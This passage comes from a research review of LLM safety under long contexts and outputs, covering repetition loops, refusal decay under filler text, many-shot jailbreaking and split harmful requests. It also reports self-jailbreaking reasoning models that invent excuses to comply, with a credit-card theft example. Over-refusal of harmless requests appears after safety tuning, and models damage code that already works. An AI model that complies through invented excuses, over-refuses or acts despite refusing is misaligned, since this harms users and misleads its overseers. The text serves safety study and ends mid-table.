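where p is the teacher's 30%. With five candidates, each gets 14%, so greedy decoding restates the fact every time, although the teacher usually moves forward.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this looping in a small network trained to navigate graphs. Five paths led away from a junction, and only one reached the goal. The walks in the training data moved toward the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. With greedy decoding, the trained network mostly shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter and the right choice was easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

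Loops also arose when no step was hard. In a second version, each example walk took a random path to its end and started again if the path was wrong. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained network came close, but it tended to favor the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, this slight preference sent it down one path an average of 11.84 times, and it reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. At higher temperatures, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

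Greedy decoding never selects the network's second-ranked path, yet that path stayed the same between consecutive visits 60.29% of the time, so the network was not just copying its earlier choices. When the researchers changed the example walks to slightly favor unvisited paths, looping under greedy decoding stopped completely.

A small amount of repetition in the training data can make either kind of loop harder to leave. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the network behaved normally until it had repeated a loop a few times, and then its probability of repeating it again rose toward 1. Real training data also contain some highly repetitive text.

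Raising the temperature helps when learning errors are small. In the second version of the task, the trained network's walks at a temperature of 1 were about as long as its teacher's. In a version with a hard step, its walks were still 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's, because the network kept giving the useful step too little probability. Similarly, real reasoning models' loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but students still wrote longer responses than their teachers. These tests went no higher than a temperature of 1, so avoiding most loops does not require the higher temperatures at which Howard and colleagues saw refusals weaken.

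### Loop rates and model size

Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Of these, 300 are high-precision arithmetic, such as long division and calculating square roots to many digits, and 400 are puzzles that require long recursive reasoning, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table shows some of their results.

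| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
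| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

They found no significant link between looping and model size, which appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because in their data statement loops became less common with size in both the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, but numerical loops became more common in Qwen3, so its total barely changed. Numerical loops probably have a different cause, since they are also common in models without reasoning training. A long decimal expansion may contain many repeated digits, which fill the recent context and make further repetition more likely.

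Duan and colleagues also find no link with distillation. One distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on only 15.4% of the problems, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B, so distillation does not always cause loops. The gap that Pipis and colleagues found concerns how well a particular student model learned from its teacher.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own text made little difference to looping in one direct comparison, though it could plausibly reduce it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had this extra training, looped on 41.9% of the 700 problems, compared with 41.2% for Phi-4-reasoning. Pipis and colleagues saw a similarly limited effect in the same two models.

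Loops are much rarer on problems that were not chosen to provoke them. On AIME 2025, none of the models that Duan and colleagues tested looped on more than 10% of problems, and almost none of the company-run models looped at all. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek student looped on 6.7%, whereas Pipis and colleagues measured 37% with greedy decoding. Much of that gap probably comes from the sampling settings, although the two teams also defined loops differently.

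### What counts as a loop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, sort the responses of reasoning models into four states, according to how often the model stops to check, revise or restart an earlier conclusion:

- Direct answering has no such episodes.
- Effective reflection has one to five, and they contribute to the solution.
- Excessive reflection has more than five, and the later ones add little.
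- Persistent looping repeats nearly identical wording until the response reaches the length limit.

They measure repetition by comparing a response with normal ones:

ρ = max (rₙ / average rₙ in normal responses), for n = 2, 3 and 4

Here rₙ is the share of a response's n-token sequences taken up by the most frequent one. A response counts as a loop if it reaches the length limit and ρ is at least 2. If the most common two-token sequence normally makes up 1% of a response, 2% is enough to meet the second condition. This is a low threshold, so the definition depends heavily on the length limit.

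Other teams use quite different rules.

| Study | A response counts as a loop if |
|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | some 30-gram appears at least 20 times |
| Xu and colleagues | at most 20% of its tokens are distinct, it compresses to 12% of its size or less, and it runs to at least 2,480 of 2,500 allowed tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | it reaches the length limit and ρ is at least 2 |

A response that repeats a paragraph 25 times and then recovers counts as a loop only under the first rule, so loop rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

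All three rules also depend on repeated wording, which can appear late. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal state as it wrote them. Before any sentence repeated, the model was already cycling through the same few groups, making the same points in different words. Zhang and colleagues would call this excessive reflection.

### Loops made of refusals

Safety text can itself become the repeated content. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, observed this with methods that leave a model's weights alone and intervene while it writes. SafeDecoding, for example, mixes the model's predictions with those of a second model that has had extra safety training:

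p = p_model + α (p_expert − p_model)

A large α makes refusals more likely, but it can also make the model less likely to stop. Suppose that after a complete refusal, the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 90%, the expert gives it 20%, and α is 0.9. The mixture gives it only 27%. If a token that starts another apology has a higher probability, greedy decoding continues, and each repeated refusal makes the next one more likely.

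In an example from a related method, Vicuna-7B began to comply with a harmful request, stopped mid-sentence and then wrote the same one-sentence refusal more than ten times. Shen and colleagues also saw repetitive refusals to requests that did not clearly break any rule, but they do not report how often. A strong intervention during generation caused the repetition, so the example does not show that ordinary safety training produces refusal loops.

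Their remedy is to detect refusal phrases and then allow at most 128 more tokens, ending at a complete sentence where possible. They report that this does not change how often the model refuses. A refusal loop does little direct harm, but it gives the user no explanation or useful alternative. A test that searches for refusal phrases would count the loop as a normal refusal.

### Trained behavior inside a loop

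None of these studies measured whether a model still refuses harmful requests during a loop or just after one. They mostly used math problems, puzzles and long documents, so the models had little reason to refuse.

A verbatim loop is unlikely to make a response more harmful, because it adds nothing new. If the repeated passage contains dangerous instructions, the user already has them after the first copy. The risk may be greater when the loop ends, because the model then has to write new text after thousands of repeated tokens, which have drawn attention away from the original instructions. A user might also send a harmful request at that point.

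There is slightly more evidence about honesty. Duan and colleagues found that statement loops often follow sentences such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". Zhang and colleagues quote a model that concluded a misleading problem was flawed, then went back over the same equations until it reached the 16,384-token limit without answering. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model that could use thousands of tokens correcting one television episode's title. At one point the model wrote "I am looping" and continued to loop.

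In the first two cases, the model wrote something close to an honest answer but did not stop and give it. In the third, it recognized the loop without stating that it might not know the title. This resembles the earlier finding that models can detect that a text is harmful without acting on it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples cannot show how often honesty fails this way. They do suggest that a model can have the right conclusion in its context and still not use it.

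### Stopping a loop as it forms

Because loops change a model's internal state early, software can sometimes predict them. Duan and colleagues give each sentence a score xᵢ, based on how closely the model's internal state resembles a loop, and keep a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal responses, so the total builds up when scores stay high and falls back after a brief rise. The software gives a warning when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it predicted 64–76% of statement loops, with average lead times of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began.

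It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. When loops are rare, this means most of its alarms are false. For example, if 10% of responses loop and the software catches 74% of them with a 24% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in four is correct. Ending every flagged response would therefore cut off a lot of useful reasoning.

LoopGuard, the method of Xu and colleagues, waits until the repetition is clear and then changes what the model can attend to:

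1. It monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions.
2. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it removes the repeated text from the key-value cache.
3. It keeps the first 32 tokens of the context, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text that did not repeat.
4. The model continues writing. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps even less of the recent text.

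Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts that nearly always caused loops. LoopGuard reduced the loop rate from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Timing mattered, since pruning the cache constantly still left 79.8% of responses looping. On a separate test of questions that draw on several documents, the score rose slightly, from 50.5 to 53.6.

The starting rates do not show how often loops occur in normal use, because one set of prompts told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat. LoopGuard could also affect safety in a way these experiments did not test. If a company's safety rules at the start of a prompt are longer than 32 tokens, LoopGuard may remove much of them from the model's working context just as the model starts writing new text.

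Zhang and colleagues instead adjust attention directly, moving it back toward the pattern in normal responses when their classifier predicts a loop. This lowered the average loop rate across five models from 37.0% to 27.2%, while accuracy on normal questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Most of the loops came from inputs designed to cause them. The researchers say spontaneous loops are too rare to collect in large numbers, so it is not clear how well the method works on them.

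### Training loops away

In July 2026, Liquid AI, a language model developer, described Antidoom, a training method that targets the point where a loop starts. The company attributes loops to three causes that act together: training makes some tokens, such as "Wait", too likely when the model is uncertain; recent text becomes more likely to recur; and low-temperature sampling removes the randomness that could break the loop.

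Antidoom finds the exact token that begins a loop and trains the model to prefer coherent alternatives at that position. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, uses the same recipe and gives more detail:

1. The developers collect looping responses and mark the token that starts each loop as the rejected choice.
2. They take other tokens that the model itself considered plausible at the same position as the preferred choices.
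3. They train a small set of added weights on these single-token preferences. A penalty keeps the model's other logits close to their original values.

The Jais developers run this stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its use in a model family from November 2026 shows that looping is still a practical problem.

Liquid AI reports that an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model looped in 10.2% of responses to hard math and coding prompts, and in 1.4% after Antidoom training. The model's scores on other evaluations also improved, which the company attributes to the reduced looping. This suggests that at least some responses that would have looped now reached a correct answer.

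However, changing one token does not teach a model the step it found hard. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested small edits to the network instead. The edits kept reducing loops in the two smaller models, but in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, they mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction in varying words. The paper links the remaining failures to missing facts, which reducing repetition cannot supply. Antidoom works differently and may avoid this problem, but a test that counts only verbatim loops would not show whether it does.

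A model that loops less often spends less time in a state that its safety training probably did not cover. But a lower loop rate does not show how the model behaves when it does loop. At a loop rate of 1.4%, a model would still loop on about 14,000 of a million similarly hard prompts. Developers would have to test refusals and honesty in those responses separately, and a successful repair leaves them fewer examples to test.

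## Refusals after very long inputs

Current models accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more. Safety training uses mostly short examples, so even coherent inputs of this length are probably off-distribution for it. Agents, models that use software tools over many steps, reach these lengths in ordinary use because every file and search result they read stays in the context.

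### Filler around a harmful task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests agents on harmful tasks using simulated tools. They used the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. This made it more likely that a failure came from the filler rather than the task's difficulty. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed, and another model to judge whether it had refused. They also ran harmless tasks in the same way.

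They used four kinds of filler:

- random tokens
- fiction with no connection to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on related topics
- descriptions of other tasks, which the prompt told the agent to ignore

The filler came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds to a request. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

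| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to 40% | fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | mostly 10–20%, with a jump near the model's length limit | fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

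The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives a rate of about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%.

The kind of filler also affected GPT-4.1-nano, which completed the most harmful work when the filler was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. Both models lost performance faster when random filler came after the task, where it separated the instructions from the work. These comparisons used the completion score on harmful tasks, so they show which filler disrupted the agents most but don't show which filler made them refuse.

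### Reading refusals beside ability

Grok 4 Fast refused less often as inputs grew longer, but at 200,000 tokens it was unlikely to complete harmful tasks because it could not complete harmless ones either. Its lack of ability limited the harm, not its safety training, so a later model that handled long inputs better could become dangerous if its refusals did not improve too.

Shorter inputs matter more because the model can still act on them. Grok began to refuse somewhat less after about 5,000 tokens, but its ability collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Between those lengths, it completed harmful tasks at close to the same rate as without filler, so the lower refusal rate did not lead to much more harm.

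GPT-4.1-nano seems to have become safer, since it completed only about a third as much harmful work at 200,000 tokens. Most of that drop has a less reassuring explanation. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If the two effects were independent, they would reduce harmful work to

0.5 × (0.60 / 0.95) ≈ 0.32

of its original level, which matches the measured drop. Lost ability therefore accounts for more of the change than the added refusals do.

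Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that many of the added refusals did not come from safety training either. A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it cannot help, and a judge could easily label this a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its ability continued to fall, which is hard to explain if long inputs simply made it more cautious. Counting refusals of harmless tasks at the same length would help test whether confusion is the cause, because it should increase those refusals too.

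DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the clearest evidence about safety because it kept most of its ability on long inputs. As inputs grew to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and its harmful score rose a little.

The study also used only 44 tasks, each run at least three times, so differences between categories of harm are based on a few tasks. The researchers accessed the models through online services, which may apply their own safety filters.

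### Refusing after the work has begun

An agent can refuse as soon as it reads a task or after making several tool calls. A later refusal may come too late to prevent harm. For example, an agent might search for the material a harmful post needs and then decline to publish it. The record would show a refusal, although the user would already have the search results.

Hadeliya and colleagues counted a refusal as delayed if the agent had made at least one tool call first. Only a small share of refusals were delayed, but the share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that long inputs make it harder for a model to detect harm from the task description, so it refuses only when it reaches an openly harmful step. Alternatively, the model may assess each step separately, and early steps such as searching are harmless on their own.

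*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they could refuse a request in text and still make the tool call. In the worst cases, models used tools to carry out 66% of the requests they refused in chat. These failures did not depend on long inputs, but they show why a refusal label is weak evidence of what an agent does. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, instead classifies the whole trajectory as a safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion or unnecessary refusal.

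### Harmful aims that a model must infer

In AgentHarm, the user states the harmful task outright, but a long document can contain a harmful aim that no single passage states. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. They inserted each request, either whole or split into incomplete parts, into text from old books and ended with a neutral question that required the model to use the inserted information. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any answer below 5 counted as safe. The table shows the average share of safe answers.

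| How the text presented the request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two parts to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three parts, each depending on the one before | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four parts with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

When the request was explicit, length alone had little effect on most models. At 64,000 tokens, 14 of the 15 models still gave safe answers at least 91% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55%. Splitting the request had a much larger effect. Even without filler, it lowered the average rate of safe answers from 100% to 55%, and 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it further to 42%. Nearly all of the drop from length had appeared by 16,000 tokens.

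When requests were split up in 64,000-token inputs, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 75–82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 42–58%, and Gemini 3 Flash 2–14%.

Because the scoring counts any incomplete answer as safe, a model could score well by failing to put the parts together. Fu and colleagues checked for this by splitting harmless requests in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, still correctly reconstructed 95–100% of the harmless aims, but it had become much less safe, answering safely on only 40–53% of the harmful ones. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The check did not cover Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, whose rate of safe answers on four-part requests rose from 29% without filler to 64% at 64,000 tokens. That increase could reflect greater safety or a failure to put the parts together.

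More reasoning effort raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe answers to split requests at 64,000 tokens, from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. The researchers also read the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 72.7% of its responses combined the parts without recognizing the result as harmful, and another 20.3% gave a warning but complied. At high effort, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. In most of the low-effort failures, the written reasoning contains no sign that the model recognized the harm, unlike the earlier cases in which models registered harm and continued anyway.

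Extra safety training helped, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. Two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 82.3% and 55.0% of split requests safely, compared with 34.2% for the original. In another test, they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, while the original refused 1.6%.

### Prompts filled with examples

Long inputs first drew attention as a safety problem because of their content. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that this ability also works against safety training. They filled prompts with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. On the tasks they tested, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but it consistently copied the behavior after 256.

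The effect followed a power law:

−average log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting point, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, a typical harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03% after one example, 2% after four, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. A test with only a few examples would make the model look safe.

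Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that ordinary in-context learning causes the effect. Larger models learned faster from the examples. Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the example above, doubling C to 16 would quadruple the number of examples needed to reach the same probability, so the training delays the failure without preventing it. Training directly on prompts of up to ten such examples had the same limitation. A warning placed around the prompt worked much better in one test, cutting successful attacks from 61% to 2%, but the researchers did not measure its effect on ordinary requests.

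The results for later models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four models gave harmful answers to 80 requests, with and without many harmful examples.

| Model | Direct request | With many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 22.5% |
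| Mistral-7B | 58% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% |

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples in a plain question-and-answer format had no effect on GPT-5.4, but that presenting the same content differently could still weaken its refusals. Developers seem to have dealt with the simplest version of the problem in at least some models.

### Length without harmful examples

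A prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long, so the early experiments could not fully separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied the two separately in Llama and Qwen models. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with examples of different sizes, so the same length could hold 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The rate of harmful answers depended mainly on length. In the Llama models, harmless examples weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones, and meaningless placeholder text also weakened them.

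Harmful examples made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers, but harmless ones did not. The chat version resisted harmful examples better than the base model but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts. That training may have taught the model to discount harmful examples without teaching it to keep refusing after a long stretch of harmless text.

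However, harmful answers in these experiments peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, became less common, and then increased again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues also opened most of their prompts with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. When the instruction was innocuous, the models mostly resisted until close to their length limit. The results therefore show that long filler can strengthen another attack, but not that models generally become less safe as inputs get longer.

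### Distance between a request and its answer

Part of the effect of length may come from the distance between the request and the answer. Shah and colleagues found that a harmful request was more likely to succeed when long harmless text separated it from the answer than when it came at the end of the prompt. They suggest that refusals in safety training usually come right after the request, so models are rarely trained to refuse a request that appeared 20,000 tokens earlier. They also found that unrelated text had much less effect than text on the same subject, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of placeholder text in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

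Agents create this kind of distance as they work. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests about images, with and without tools for examining the image. Every model refused less often when it had tools. The average share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

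Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that will comply has more reason to keep calling tools than one that will refuse. A second experiment avoids this problem by repeating the original request and image just before the answer. The repetition reduced failures by 7.6% on average and helped in every model. The modest improvement suggests that the distance between the request and the answer is only part of the cause.

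*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated distance and dilution from length more cleanly, though it tested safety classifiers rather than chat models. These classifiers label text safe or unsafe, and developers train them almost entirely on short passages. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, their average detection rate fell from 76.0% at 250 words to 25.1% at 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, the rate fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length therefore accounts for about 18 points of the 51-point drop, and most of the rest comes from the shrinking proportion of unsafe text. The classifiers' attention to the unsafe passage also fell by a factor of three to five.

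A long gap between request and answer may matter because safety training rarely includes one, so distance and short training examples are not really competing explanations. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same refusals, adding long harmless text to the examples for only one copy. None of these experiments did this.

A long history can also make a model safer. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven open models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before giving them a harmful one. All seven acted more safely after the ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 5.7% of harmful tasks when they came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model at the start, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. The average gain was 23 points on AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues padded with filler.

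The models stayed just as good at harmless tasks, so they had not simply become confused. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with short agreeable phrases, Llama 3.1 8B became even safer, at 92%, but such replacements also made agents worse at later work. Sun and colleagues think that a series of ordinary tasks brings out the model's trained character as a careful agent. The order of the text may also matter, since the harmful request came directly before the reply. A history of well-formed tasks also probably resembles agent training data much more than 200,000 random tokens do.

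## Honesty and refusal in very long outputs

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent's code, notes and tool calls can add up to far more. Such outputs are harder to study than long inputs because a researcher can add filler to an input without changing the task, but has little control over how much a model writes. Models usually write more when a task is hard, so if long outputs contain more errors, the length may have caused them, or the difficulty of the task may have caused both.

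### How an early error becomes a premise

A model cannot delete a token it has written. If it names the wrong university in a biography, the error becomes part of the text from which it predicts everything afterward. Writers seldom contradict themselves within a document, so the model will most likely continue as if the error were true, and may add a professor or a classmate to match.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested how well models repair faulty programs when given a correct diagnosis of the bug, an incorrect one or none. Open-source models did worse with an incorrect diagnosis than with none. The false premise came from the prompt rather than the model's own earlier text, but the model receives both as part of its context. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, however, models that reasoned before answering largely avoided building on the wrong totals in their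 history.

Factual accuracy could also fall over a long answer even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. A model asked to write all it can about a minor historical figure will probably start with the best-known facts, which appeared many times in its training data, and end with facts that appeared once or twice. The last paragraphs would then contain more mistakes because they cover rarer facts. Asking about the later facts in separate short prompts would help distinguish the two causes. The preceding text probably caused any mistakes that disappeared, whereas the model never learned the facts it still got wrong. When the model hasn't learned the facts, the honest response is to stop or admit uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with a request for 3,000 words.

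### Reasoning into compliance

A false premise can also undo a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes reasoning models that invent an innocent explanation for a harmful request and then comply, even though the user has not tried to trick them. When one user asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a store, the model noted that this was a serious crime, suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and then outlined a plan. Other models decided that a request was hypothetical or for a story.

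Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4. Developers had further trained these models on harmless mathematics, science or code, through imitation, reinforcement learning or both. The researchers gave each model 313 harmful requests and 500 tokens to reason, and another model rated the final answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Between 60% and 95% of the reasoning models' answers were harmful, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from.

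The researchers used a low threshold for harm, 2 on the five-point scale. In a closer study of 102 cases from one model, s1.1-7B, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they outlined how to carry out the request. Qi and colleagues counted only a score of 5, so they would probably have recorded few of these answers as harmful. The change from under 5% is still very large, because the researchers scored the original models the same way.

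Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers involved invented excuses. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers directly asked three of the reasoning models whether each request was safe, the models labeled 95–99% of the requests unsafe. The training had therefore left their ability to recognize harmful requests almost intact.

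To explain why the models complied anyway, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the internal state of s1.1-7B, one associated with complying and the other with judging a request harmful. Reasoning training had already moved the model strongly toward compliance by the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. Writing an excuse then raised the compliance score further, by an average of 3.1, and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9.

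The researchers also had the model rewrite each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse was gone. The two scores then changed by only −0.2 and 0.1. Because the preceding text was identical, this is good evidence that the excuse caused the shift. Artificially strengthening the harmfulness direction after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

A small amount of safety data largely solved the problem. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to s1.1-7B's original training set of 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle examples, then retrained the model. The retrained model refused more than 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and kept its scores on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, so a model can reach the right answer after reasoning badly. Monitoring only this model's reasoning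 would therefore raise many false alarms, and monitoring only its answers would miss the excuses.

These failures happened within 500 tokens, so they didn't require a very long output. A lack of safety examples explains them better than length does, since 50 examples in the right format restored refusal. A longer chain of reasoning would give a model more chances both to produce an excuse and to reconsider it.

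### A formula for when good text turns bad

Two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, proposed a formula to predict when a model's output will switch from acceptable to harmful. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the journal *Patterns* published their study on October 8, 2026. If the formula is right, a long run of acceptable text can itself cause the switch.

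Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, derive it from a simplified model with a single attention head. They represent desirable content, such as "The Earth is round", by a vector B and undesirable content, such as "The Earth is flat", by a vector D. Each vector is the average of the language model's internal states for six sample phrases. The attention head combines the text so far into one vector, c. The next statement is good if the dot product c · B is larger than c · D, and bad if it is smaller. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

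Suppose that the text so far is only a prompt, A. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. If A · D is larger than A · B, the model produces bad content immediately.
2. Otherwise it starts with good content. Each good statement joins the context and pulls c toward B.
3. If B · D is larger than B · B, this pull helps bad content more than good content, and the output eventually switches.
4. If B · D is smaller than B · B, good content reinforces itself and the output can stay good indefinitely.

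The condition in step 3 can hold, even though it seems that good content should resemble itself most, because a dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. For example, if B is (0.8, 0) and D is (0.9, 0.5), then B · B is 0.64 and B · D is 0.72.

The number of good statements before the switch is

n* = (A · B − A · D) e^(A·B/τ) / [(B · D − B · B) e^(B·B/τ)]

rounded up to a whole number. Here τ is a fixed scaling factor inside the attention calculation, not the sampling temperature. The first bracket is the lead that the prompt gives to good content, and the second is how much of that lead each good statement removes. The exponentials reflect how much attention each receives. If they were equal, a lead of 0.35 and a loss of 0.1 per statement would produce a switch after four good statements.

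Johnson and Huo have changed their explanation. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they attributed the tipping point to attention that spreads too thin and suddenly "snaps". Later versions of the theory emphasize competition between good and bad content. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends the derivation to many layers, but it ignores word positions and replaces the matrices that a real model learns with ones that leave their input unchanged.

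For the main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) asked seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad content would appear immediately or later. Without two borderline cases, it was correct in 18 of 19. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports 18 of 19 for the published study.

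This result is weaker than it looks, because most of the models produced bad content right away. In an earlier test with six of the models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. So at most five cases tested whether the formula could predict anything other than an immediate switch, and the scoring did not require the exact number of good statements. The formula also handles negation badly. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad phrases, so its vector is close to theirs.

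More importantly, the seven models were all base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, so they had no safety training. Johnson and Huo argue that safety training moves B and D but does not remove the competition between them. As evidence, they cite reports of commercial chatbots giving harmful advice and match the general patterns in those reports to features of the formula. They could not measure the chatbots' internal vectors, so the comparison does not test the formula itself.

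They also analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was much more likely to be harmful if more of the earlier conversation had been harmful (odds ratio 4.7), but the length of the conversation made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no effect). This analysis used labels for each message instead of internal vectors. Many other theories also predict that harmful content will persist, since the user and the topic often stay the same, so the result for length is more informative.

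### Repairing code that already works

A model working alone for a long time must also judge when to stop. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two models to find and fix any bugs in short C++ programs, some working and some faulty. The programs were 40 submissions for each of 20 contest problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. In one version of the experiment, the model rewrote the whole file each time. In the other, it fixed only the most important bug. Both prompts said that the program might contain no bugs, and the second also told the model how to report this.

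The table shows how often one round of editing with greedy decoding repaired a faulty program or damaged a working one. Both rates apply to each group because a program could change from working to faulty and back.

| Model and type of edit | Started correct: repaired | Started correct: damaged | Started faulty: repaired | Started faulty: damaged |
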